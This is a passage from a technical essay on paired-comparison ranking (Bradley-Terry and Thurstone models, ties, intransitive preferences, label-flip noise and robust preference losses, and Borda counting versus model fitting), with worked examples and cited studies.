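The left side is the number of wins item i had, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. When comparisons are balanced, an item with a higher score always has more expected wins, so the fitted order is the order of wins, which is also the order by estimated Borda score. When comparisons are unbalanced, the fitted order also depends on the strength of each item's opponents, and an item that won six out of ten against strong opponents may finish above one that won eight out of ten against weak ones.

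The equation has no finite solution for an item that won every comparison, because the item's expected wins match its observed wins only if its win probability is exactly 1. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) describes adjustments to the fit that keep such scores finite.

As an example, suppose labellers compare each pair of three items 15 times, and the better item wins 11 times in every pair. A then has 22 wins, B has 11 + 4 = 15, and C has 8. To solve for the strengths, rewrite the equation as

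π(i) = w(i) / Σ [ m(i, j) / (π(i) + π(j)) ],

start with all strengths equal to 1, and put each answer back into the right side. The first round gives strengths in the ratio 22 : 15 : 8, or 2.75 : 1.88 : 1. The second gives 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 and the third 3.76 : 2.03 : 1. They settle at 4 : 2 : 1, which we can check by hand. A should beat B 4/6 of the time and C 4/5 of the time, which gives 10 + 12 = 22 wins. B should win 5 + 10 = 15 and C should win 3 + 5 = 8.

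The table shows this fit beside a second, quite different set of results.

| Pair | Wins, first set | Wins, second set | Bradley-Terry fit to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 10 |
| B over C | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 10 |
| A over C | 11 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 12 |

In the second set, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C beats A by 8 to 7. The majorities form a cycle, but the win totals are still 22, 15 and 8, so the fitted scores are the same as in the first set. Because the scores don't show the cycle, finding it requires comparing the fitted and observed wins for each pair.

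Hamilton and colleagues retell a 1963 proof that only the Bradley-Terry model ignores cycles in this way. If total wins are sufficient, then reversing a cycle of results (A beat B, B beat C, C beat A) cannot change the likelihood, since everyone's total stays the same. The odds of A beating C must therefore equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, and only the Bradley-Terry model has that property. They also present the same fact more favourably, by showing that the Bradley-Terry table has the greatest entropy among all tables of win probabilities that match the observed totals, so in a sense it assumes the least beyond those totals.

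### Why the two models usually fit equally well

Thurstone's model has no such simple statistic, but it gives similar results. For the first set of results above, Case V gives fitted win probabilities of 66.3%, 66.3% and 79.9%, compared with 66.7%, 66.7% and 80% for Bradley-Terry. For the second set, which contains a cycle, the Thurstone figures are only about one percentage point lower.

Hamilton and colleagues report that fits of the two models are usually very similar in practice, citing Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). The fits are similar because the two curves nearly coincide once we match their units, which are arbitrary. If we divide Bradley-Terry gaps by 1.702 before applying the normal curve, the two models' win probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point. The table uses this scale to show how often the worse item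 wins.

| Bradley-Terry gap | Upsets, Bradley-Terry | Upsets, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.02% |

At a gap of 3, separating the two models' predictions by two standard errors would take more than 2,000 comparisons of a single pair. The predictions differ substantially only in the tails. At a gap of 6, Bradley-Terry predicts about twelve times as many upsets as Thurstone. The difference is even larger if we match the slopes of the curves exactly at zero, in which case Thurstone predicts an upset rate of 0.009%. Labels are poor evidence for choosing between the models in the tails, because one careless click in 200 would produce more upsets than either model predicts.

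The tails of the error distribution affect the fit slightly. Bradley-Terry gives equal weight to every departure from the expected number of wins. Thurstone's model gives a departure more weight when one item is a strong favourite, about twice as much when the favourite should win 99.9% of the time as when the two items are equal.

*A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) shows that the two models belong to one family. In this family, two players score points at random moments, each at their own rate, and the first to reach r points wins. Setting r = 1 gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model. As r increases, the time each player needs becomes closer to normally distributed, and the win probabilities approach Thurstone's.

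A similar pattern appears in real data. Cattelan fits Thurstone's model to the choices of 303 Vienna students, who said for each pair of six foreign universities where they would rather spend a semester. The model gives London a 66% chance of beating Paris. The students preferred London by 186 to 91, with 26 undecided, which is also 66% if each university gets half of the undecided votes. The fitted order is London, Paris, Barcelona, St. Gallen, Milan, Stockholm, the same as the order from counting wins. The closest call is between Barcelona and St. Gallen. Students preferred St. Gallen by 144 to 134 when comparing the two directly, but Barcelona finishes narrowly ahead because of its results against the other four.

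### Ties

Splitting undecided votes in half is a makeshift. Two standard extensions of Bradley-Terry give ties a probability of their own.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that labellers name a winner only when the difference between the two impressions exceeds a threshold. Item i then beats item j with probability

π(i) / (π(i) + θπ(j)),

where θ is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. The same formula with i and j exchanged gives j's chance of winning, and the remainder is the chance of a tie.

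Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third outcome with a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' strengths:

P(i wins) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j) + ν√(π(i)π(j))),

P(tie) = ν√(π(i)π(j)) / (π(i) + π(j) + ν√(π(i)π(j))).

With θ = 1.5 and ν = 0.5, both models predict ties in 20% of comparisons between equal items. When one item is four times as strong as the other, ties fall to 13% under Rao-Kupper and 17% under Davidson. Davidson's version keeps more of the original model because comparisons that produce a winner still follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and an item's wins plus half its ties replace its total wins. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) extends both approaches to graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better".

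These models assume that ties depend only on the gap between the two items, which is doubtful. Cattelan also fits a threshold version of Thurstone's model to the students' choices, and the estimated threshold implies that about 12% of students would be undecided between two equally popular universities. Milan and Barcelona were nearly equal in popularity, but 22% were undecided between them. Perhaps many students knew little about either. She also reviews models that let the threshold vary between people or pairs.

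### What both models take for granted

Apart from ties, every model so far has the form

p(i, j) = F(s(i) − s(j)),

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This says that one number per item is enough, that any labeller can stand in for any other, and that error vanishes as the gap grows. The usual method of fitting also treats all labels as independent. Most of the Vienna students judged all 15 pairs, however, and someone who likes big cities will favour London every time, so several thousand labels from 303 people contain less information than the same number from different people. Cattelan reviews models that allow for this dependence, and considers them more realistic but harder to fit.

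Other causes of conflicting labels have no separate term in the formula. It assumes that errors become rarer as the gap in quality grows, so it doesn't fit careless slips that are equally likely at any gap. If labellers share a bias towards long answers, the bias raises those answers' scores. Lasting differences in preference between labellers look like a small difference in quality. A 70/30 split gives a fitted Bradley-Terry gap of 0.85, whether it comes from settled tastes or from error.

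Both models predict *strong stochastic transitivity*, and so does any model of the same form with a different curve. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two win probabilities. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that A beat C at least half the time. If people's choices violate even the weak condition, neither model can be right, and changing the curve will not help.

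### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce intransitive choices. He made five gambles, *a* to *e*, whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The black sector of a spinner showed the chance of winning, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when the gambles were far apart. They would then prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *e*, but *e* to *a*.

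He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had them choose between each pair 20 times over five weeks. By his test, five of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. The first student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time. In a second experiment, 15 preselected students chose between college applicants and produced intransitive triples 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if weak stochastic transitivity held. Some students found it hard to believe they had made intransitive choices, and most said afterwards that people are and should be transitive.

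Later researchers disputed the statistics. According to *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution and that only one student's violation was statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis in 2005 favoured Tversky again. Regenwetter and colleagues also make the more basic objection that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. Their example is a professor who always picks the nearest of three meeting places, but teaches in a different building each day. Her order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A each two-thirds of the time.

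They therefore tested a different hypothesis, that each choice follows a transitive order, which may change from one choice to the next. This hypothesis permits the professor's cycle but rules out more patterns of choice overall than weak stochastic transitivity does. Only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from it. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, and found two significant departures in 54 tests, both by the same person.

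This is a good defence of the idea that people's preferences are transitive at any given moment, but a much weaker defence of the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models, which need one fixed score per item. The hypothesis of changing transitive orders fits the choices of Tversky's first student acceptably (p = 0.34). But the five gambles won 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40 of their 80 comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit makes them almost equal, with every win probability between 44% and 56%. The observed proportions range from 15% to 85%. A chi-squared test of the fit gives about 48 on 6 degrees of freedom. If the repeated choices were independent, chance would produce this result less than once in ten million times.

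It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Tversky chose the gambles and the students to bring out the effect, and he notes that several earlier experiments found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. His explanation is also in doubt, since Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit the family of rules Tversky proposed. The cause is still debated, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares rival accounts. The professor's example is a greater concern for a table of labels from many people, because the same cycle appears if her three days are replaced by three equal groups of labellers, each with a consistent order. With balanced comparisons, both models would then give all three items the same score.

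## What do careless or flipped labels do to the fitted ranking?

A careless click can reverse a label however far apart the two items are, and neither the Thurstone nor the Bradley-Terry model allows for this. The simplest way to add slips is to assume that a labeller judges the pair as usual, but records the opposite of that judgement with a fixed probability ε, the *flip rate*. An item that would win with probability P then wins with probability

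(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

At a flip rate ε of 10%, a win probability of 50% stays at 50%, 73% becomes 68%, and 98% becomes 88%. No item can win more than 90% of the time. Answering at random on some share of the pairs has the same effect as a flip rate of half that share. Researchers also use the flip model to simulate labellers. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for systems that learn from comparisons, simulates labellers who choose by a version of the Bradley-Terry model and then reverse the choice with probability ε.

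### Balanced comparisons keep the order

Slips shrink every win probability's distance from one half by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the gaps between Borda scores shrink by that factor too, so their order stays the same. The Bradley-Terry order also stays the same, because under balanced comparisons it is the order of total wins. However, the fitted Bradley-Terry strengths move closer together. When ε is 10%, three items with strengths in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 get fitted strengths of about 2.9 : 1.7 : 1.

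Thurstone's model also keeps the items in the right order, given enough labels. Even with careless or flipped labels, the better of two items has the higher win probability against every opponent. If a fit scored the worse item higher, swapping the two scores would make the labels more probable, so that fit could not be the best one.

When careless mistakes flip a fraction ε of labels at random, the differences between items' win rates shrink to 1 − 2ε times their original size, while the random variation stays about the same. An equally reliable ranking therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, derive the same factor for an unusual case in which a survey platform deliberately reverses some answers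 at random to hide each person's preferences. They show that no method can do much better in the worst case, even though the platform knows the flip rate exactly.

### Unlimited labels, wrong order

When comparisons are unbalanced, slips can change the order of the items. Suppose five items have true Bradley-Terry scores W = 0, X = 1, Y = 2, B = 3 and A = 4, and labellers compare only four pairs and flip 10% of their labels. The table gives the win probability of the better item in each pair.

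| Pair | True gap | Without slips | With slips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| X and Y | 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| Y and B | 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| W and A | 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 2.05 |

The four pairs link the five items without forming a loop, so the Bradley-Terry model can fit each pair's gap separately and match every win probability exactly. The fitted gap is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the win probability once slips are included. With W's score set to zero, A scores 2.05. B is three small steps above W, each with a fitted gap of 0.776, so it scores 3 × 0.776 = 2.33. B therefore ranks above A, although A's true score is a full point higher.

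The order reverses because slips shrink large gaps more than small ones. The gap of 1 shrinks by 22% and the gap of 4 by 49%. At this flip rate, labels on a single pair can never support a fitted gap above log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, however much better one item is. A chain of small gaps can add up to more than that. More labels only make the wrong order look more certain. The reversal begins at a flip rate of about 4.9%.

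The ranking depends heavily on which pairs labellers compare. If they also compare A with B, as often as they compare the other pairs, the fitted scores become 0, 0.62, 1.23, 1.85 and 2.46, and A ranks first again. The risk arises when some items are compared only with much weaker ones, as might happen if an evaluator tests each new item against an old, weak reference.

Bradley-Terry can produce a ranking that someone would call wrong even when no labels are mistaken. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with policies, programs that choose an AI system's actions. One policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. Another scores 0.8 or 0.9, for an average of 0.85. The first policy gets the higher score in 70% of head-to-head comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it first despite its lower average. Each comparison is correct but leaves out how badly the first policy fails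 when it loses. Confidence intervals from resampling the data do not prevent the mistake.

### The price of one contradictory label

Fitting either model means finding the scores that make the labels most probable. Each label's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. When a label contradicts a gap of x, the Bradley-Terry penalty is log(1 + e^x), which is almost exactly x when the gap is large. Thurstone's penalty is −log Φ(−x), with x in units of the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. It grows like x²/2, because the tail of the normal distribution falls off like e^(−x²/2). The gaps in the next table are on the Bradley-Terry scale, so they are divided by 1.702 to compute Thurstone's penalty.

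| Gap contradicted | Bradley-Terry penalty | Thurstone penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

How far a label moves the scores depends on the slope of its penalty, which is how quickly the penalty falls as the gap between the two items' scores narrows. This slope never exceeds 1 under Bradley-Terry, but it keeps rising with the gap under Thurstone.

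Suppose an item has won 50 of 100 comparisons with an equal opponent and all 100 with an opponent 8 points weaker, and hold both opponents' scores fixed. If a misclick had turned one of the wins over the weaker opponent into a loss, Bradley-Terry would lower the item's score by 0.04, as much as for one more loss among the 100 comparisons with its equal. Thurstone would lower it by 0.13 on the same scale, as much as for three more of those losses.

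So slips distort the fit of Thurstone's model more, at least when the fit must reconcile labels about large gaps with labels about small ones. In the five-item example, each pair has its own gap, so there is nothing to reconcile. If we generate the labels from Thurstone's model on the matched scale and add flips, the fitted model also reverses A and B once the flip rate reaches about 5%.

### Errors on far-apart pairs

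Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, start from a related property of the Bradley-Terry model, that reversing a label changes its log-probability by exactly the gap between the two items' scores. A reversed label is therefore strong evidence of a mistake when the items are far apart, but its probability barely changes when they are close. They study AI judges and ask whether a judge's overall error rate predicts how good a ranking it produces.

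In Brocai and Becker's simulation, every judge agreed with the simulated human labels on exactly 60% of comparisons, and the judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The rankings still became sharply worse as the errors moved from close pairs to far-apart ones. Brocai and Becker attribute this to the tendency of far errors to push an item's score in one direction. The best item in a set has only worse items far away from it, so every far error takes a win away from it. An item in the middle of a close group gains from some errors and loses from others. The effect shrank when they raised the level of agreement.

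They then had six AI judges rank 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality, and compared the results with human rankings. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the texts swapped. Judges that repeated their verdicts more often on the quarter of pairs farthest apart tended to produce more accurate rankings (a correlation of 0.897). For the closest quarter, the correlation was only 0.245, which could easily be chance. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, repeated its verdict on 22% of the readability pairs, yet its ranking was about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which repeated 78%.

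This study is small, with twelve data points from six models and no human labellers, and a judge can repeat a wrong verdict. But the simulation doesn't depend on who the judges are. It suggests that slips harm a ranking more than the same number of misjudgements, because slips are as common on far-apart pairs as on close ones.

### A floor on the error rate

One repair is to put the flips into the model. Instead of the logistic function σ(gap), the fit uses

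ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(gap)

as the win probability, so neither outcome ever has a probability below ε. With ε at 5%, the penalty for a contradictory label can't exceed −log 0.05, or 3.0. More usefully, the slope of the penalty falls back towards zero as the gap grows. It is 0.60 at a gap of 2, 0.24 at a gap of 4 and 0.04 at a gap of 6, compared with 0.88, 0.98 and 1.00 in the ordinary model. A label that contradicts a very large gap hardly moves the scores at all.

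This is reasonable, because a label like that is probably a slip. In the five-item example, 86% of the labels that prefer W to A are slips, and the rest are honest misjudgements. Between neighbours such as W and X, only 23% of the labels that favour the worse item are slips.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which sets a floor of this kind with ε at 5%. This was one of several changes to the plain Bradley-Terry fit that seemed helpful in their early experiments.

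The ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood has a single peak, but adding a floor can give it several, and a fitting program may stop at one that isn't the highest.

### The corrected loss

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the penalty itself. Let ℓ be the ordinary penalty for a label and ℓ′ the penalty the opposite label would have had. Their corrected loss is

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε).

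To see why it works, let ℓ now be the penalty for the label the person meant to give. With probability 1 − ε that label arrives intact, and the corrected loss is as above. With probability ε it arrives reversed, and ℓ and ℓ′ change places. The average over the two cases is

[(1 − ε)²ℓ − ε(1 − ε)ℓ′ + ε(1 − ε)ℓ′ − ε²ℓ] / (1 − 2ε).

The terms in ℓ′ cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, which leaves ℓ. On average, the flipped labels give exactly the penalty that the intended labels would have given.

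For the Bradley-Terry model, minimising the corrected loss is the same as replacing each pair's observed win share p with (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and fitting the ordinary model. In the five-item example, this returns the 88.6% to 98.2% and each 68.5% to 73.1%, and the fitted scores are again 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A floor set at 10% gives the same result.

A floor discounts labels that look like slips, whereas the corrected loss gives every label more weight, including the flipped ones. The corrected loss relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, so it can be erratic when labels are few, but it keeps the single peak of the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

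With the right ε and unlimited labels, a floor also recovers the true scores, as a theorem in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) implies. Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that a floor gives a biased loss, because its average over the flips differs from the loss on clean labels. But that bias in the loss doesn't bias the fitted scores.

A third method, *label smoothing*, uses the loss (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′. It is easy to confuse with the corrected loss, which differs only in a sign and a division. Smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain, which can stop a model from becoming overconfident on a small dataset but doesn't undo slips. For Bradley-Terry scores, it has the same effect as a second round of random flips. With ε at 10%, it gives A a score of 1.44 and B 1.83 in the five-item example, making the reversal worse.

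Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss on language models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model and instead scores an answer by how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. In their main experiment, a small model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons. A sentiment classifier picked the better review in each pair, and the researchers then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the model's reviews averaged 0.88 on the classifier with no correction, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as after training on clean labels. With a separate reward model, the averages were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, in the same order.

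This is a favourable test, because the flips followed the assumed model and the researchers knew the rate. The flip rate in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons is unknown, so the researchers tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for no correction and 39% for label smoothing. This is some evidence that the correction helps with real labels, but it doesn't show that 10% of the labels are slips, because the held-out labels also contain errors and a setting can improve accuracy for other reasons.

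### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Both the floor and the corrected loss need a value for ε. With balanced comparisons, a wrong value does little harm because it changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. In the five-item example, a wrong value matters a lot. The true flip rate there is 10%, and the table shows the results of each repair under other assumed rates.

| Assumed flip rate | Score of B | Score of A |
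|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 2.05 |
| 5% | 2.62 | 2.56 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 11% | 3.09 | 5.17 |
| 12% | 3.19 | no finite value |

An assumed rate of 5%, the rate implied by Christiano and colleagues' figure, is not quite enough to put A back on top. At 12%, A has won more often than the model allows, so its fitted score grows without limit. Just below that point, the estimates are very sensitive to the assumed rate, and moving from 10% to 11% raises A's score by more than a point.

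Correcting for slips that never happened can also reverse the order of two items. Suppose A's true score is 2.5, so B is the better item, and nobody slips. Correcting for a 5% flip rate gives A a score of 3.52 and B 3.40.

The labels in this example can't determine ε, because any rate up to 11.4% fits all four win probabilities perfectly. Estimating ε takes extra comparisons that close a loop, or pairs where one item is so obviously better that nearly every label favoring the other must be a mistake. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that ε is known and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

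### Flip rates that vary by pair

A single error rate is a crude assumption. *RE-PO*, another proposal for training language models on unreliable comparisons, lists low effort, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and deliberate sabotage among the causes of bad labels. Few of these would affect every pair equally. Some would vary between labellers, so each person would need a separate error rate. Others depend on the material, since people probably make more mistakes on two long, dense answers than on two short ones.

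Xu, Ye and colleagues therefore give each pair its own flip rate. Their model has the same formula as for a floor, but they compute ε for each pair by logistic regression from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and the model's current scores for them. Training alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the language model.

Their main test used the UltraFeedback dataset, in which GPT-4 scored the answers. They removed pairs with nearly equal scores, then flipped labels using a rule based on the same features. The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model trained on these labels picked the better answer on unflipped test pairs.

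| Labels flipped | No correction | Label smoothing | Corrected loss, one rate | Rate varies by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

At 40% flips, the corrected loss with a single rate does worse than guessing, but this is weaker evidence against a single rate than it seems. The rule reversed every label to which it gave a flip probability of at least 80% and left the rest alone. Such errors are predictable from the features, which suits a method that learns this kind of rule and violates the assumption behind a single rate. The researchers did make the test harder for their method by giving it only the lengths. The quality of the models' text also differed much less than their accuracies. At 40% flips,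 the model trained with the varying rate won 69.8% of comparisons with the starting model, against 64.4% for the model trained without correction.

Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that training recovers the right preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the flip rates converge to the right values if the preferences are already right. Neither is right when training starts, and this gap in the theory matters more for real labels. A win share of 60% could come from a close pair with no flips, or from a pair in which the better item would win 90% of the time without flips but labellers flip 37.5% of the labels. Only the assumption that flips depend on the chosen features can separate the two cases.

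The method also allows flip rates above 50%, in which case it reverses the label during training. That could correct a shared bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer without reading it, but it could just as easily override people who actually prefer long answers.

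## When does counting wins do better than fitting a model?

Each of those corrections requires a noise model and an assumption about which labels are wrong. Counting wins requires neither, but it isn't necessarily safer when labels are doubtful. If labellers compare every pair equally often, counting gives exactly the same order as a Bradley-Terry fit. The two orders can differ only when labellers compare some pairs more often than others, and then counting is often the method that gives the wrong order.

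### Two rules called Copeland

Shah and Wainwright use "Copeland counting" to mean ranking items by Borda score, or average win probability. The name can mislead because in voting theory, an item's Copeland score is the number of opponents it beats more than half the time, regardless of margin. Among the four birthday cakes, recipe A has the highest Copeland score because it beats all three others, but recipe B has the highest Borda score. Below, "counting" means ranking by Borda score.

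### A ladder of assumptions

Noise models differ in how much they assume about the matrix of win probabilities. Each row of the table gives the win probabilities for three items and the strongest assumption those probabilities satisfy.

| Assumption | A over B | B over C | A over C | Borda scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 66.7% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 |
| One score per item, any rising curve | 80.5% | 80.5% | 88.6% | 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 |
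| Weak stochastic transitivity | 55% | 95% | 55% | 0.55, 0.70, 0.25 |
| None | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 |

In the first row, the two odds of 2 to 1 multiply to 4 to 1, as Bradley-Terry requires. The second row comes from a Bradley-Terry model with score gaps of 2 and a flip rate of 10%. Its odds don't multiply; if they did, A would beat C 94% of the time. One score per item still explains the matrix if the win probability levels off at 90% as the score gap grows. In the last row, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

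Strong stochastic transitivity belongs between the second and third rows. It requires a better item to do at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. With three items, any matrix that meets this condition also fits some curve, so an example of the difference needs at least four. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives one with cars. Cars 1 to 4 travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, and their order from most to least comfortable is the same. If one car goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre, buyers always choose it. Otherwise they judge by comfort, with some error.

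| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Car 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Car 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Car 4 | 0% | 0% | 37.5% | 50% |

The argument doesn't depend on the entry for cars 2 and 3, and 75% is one value that fits. Suppose each car had a single score *s*. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so s(1) − s(2) > s(3) − s(4). Adding s(2) − s(3) to both sides gives s(1) − s(3) > s(2) − s(4), so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. In the matrix, car 1 beats car 3 87.5% of the time and car 2 beats car 4 100% of the time, so no curve can fit it.

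This may be common, because people often compare things on more than one quality. Shah and colleagues cite tests by Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) that rejected every curve they tried, although strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". Dropping the curve also loses little precision. If labellers compare every pair once, the average squared error in the estimated win probabilities can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n under strong transitivity, nearly as fast as with a known curve, but the method that achieves this has to search through all possible orders. Under weak transitivity, the worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption.

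Under strong transitivity, the Borda order matches the order the model assumes. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) notes that many ranking methods rely on this match. Under weak transitivity, the two orders can differ. In the table's third row, A wins every majority, but B has the higher Borda score because it beats C so heavily. Counting wins ranks B first however many labels there are, and so does a Bradley-Terry fit to balanced comparisons. Ranking B first is an error if the aim is the majority order, but B may be the better choice if the narrow majorities reflect mixed preferences.

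### How large must the Borda gap be?

Shah and Wainwright prove a guarantee for counting that holds for any matrix. Suppose there are n items, and each pair gets r chances of a comparison, each of which produces a label with probability p. An item then takes part in about npr comparisons. Write τ(k) for the kth highest Borda score. Counting finds exactly the top k items, with probability at least 1 − 1/n¹⁴, if

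τ(k) − τ(k+1) ≥ 8√(log n / (npr)).

The square root appears because the standard error of a win share shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The log n factor appears because many items must all fall on the right side of the cut.

A proven limit also applies to every other method. If the gap is only one seventh of √(log n / (npr)), then for some matrices any method fails at least one time in seven, even if the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the analyst knows it. Counting is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

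That constant is large. The two gaps differ by a factor of 56, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the bounds on the number of labels differ by a factor of about 3,100. With 100 items and a Borda gap of 0.05, the guarantee needs about 118,000 comparisons per item, while the limit shows only that fewer than about 38 would not be enough. A normal approximation suggests that a few thousand would usually be enough. The theorem is therefore useful for seeing how the required number grows, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

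The guarantee needs no assumption about the matrix because Shah and Wainwright define the correct ranking as the Borda order. It doesn't cover recovering the majority order in the example with 55% and 95%.

### Shah and Wainwright's experiments

Shah and Wainwright compared counting wins with the algorithm from Chen and Suh's *Spectral MLE* (2015), which assumes the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm makes a first estimate of the scores and then refines them one item at a time. Shah and Wainwright simulated labels on 500 items in six ways, 50 times each, and used both methods to pick the top 125.

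| Simulated labels | Counting | Spectral MLE |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Always right | Always right |
| Thurstone | Always right | Always right |
| Bradley-Terry, plus one item that breaks transitivity | Always right | Fails |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Always right | Often fails |
| Two groups of labellers with opposite orders | Always right | Often fails |
| Bradley-Terry with too few labels | Some errors | More errors |

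Counting was also at least about 100,000 times faster. In the third simulation, the odd item always beat one quarter of the others and always lost to the rest.

These results are weaker evidence against model fitting than they look. All six simulations compared every pair equally often, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would have produced the same ranking as counting wins. The failures came from Spectral MLE's particular way of estimating the scores.

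Shah and Wainwright also used three small sets of real labels from Mechanical Turk, with known right answers. Each set had 8 to 16 items and 184 to 408 comparisons. Workers judged which of two pairs of cities was further apart (17% of labels were wrong), which of two piano notes was higher (20%), and which of two texts had more spelling mistakes (40%). Counting found the top quarter of the items more accurately than Spectral MLE in all three sets, though the spelling results fluctuated a lot. The researchers chose the pairs at random, so these comparisons were roughly balanced too.

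### Bradley-Terry fitting is sturdier than its assumptions

Not every method that works under Bradley-Terry is equally fragile. *Rank Centrality* (2012) proposed scoring items by a random walk. From the current item, the walk picks an opponent at random and moves to it with a probability equal to that opponent's share of wins over the current item. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. If Bradley-Terry holds, these shares are proportional to the strengths, because the walk then moves from i to j exactly as often as from j to i:

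π(i) × π(j)/(π(i) + π(j)) = π(j) × π(i)/(π(i) + π(j)).

A later version, *Rank Centrality Ranking from pair wise comparisons* (2017), reports that the method did as well as maximum likelihood on simulated Bradley-Terry labels.

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, studied which methods converge, given enough labels, to a ranking that disagrees with as few majorities as possible when Bradley-Terry does not hold. Under their "low-noise" condition, if i beats j more than half the time, i also has the higher Borda score. This condition is weaker than strong transitivity but stronger than weak transitivity. A "generalised" version allows the score to weight some opponents more than others. The table shows which methods have a guarantee under each condition.

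| Method | Bradley-Terry | Low noise | Generalised low noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | Yes | No | No |
| Least squares on log-odds (HodgeRank) | Yes | No | No |
| Borda score, averaged pair by pair | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood | Yes | Yes | No |
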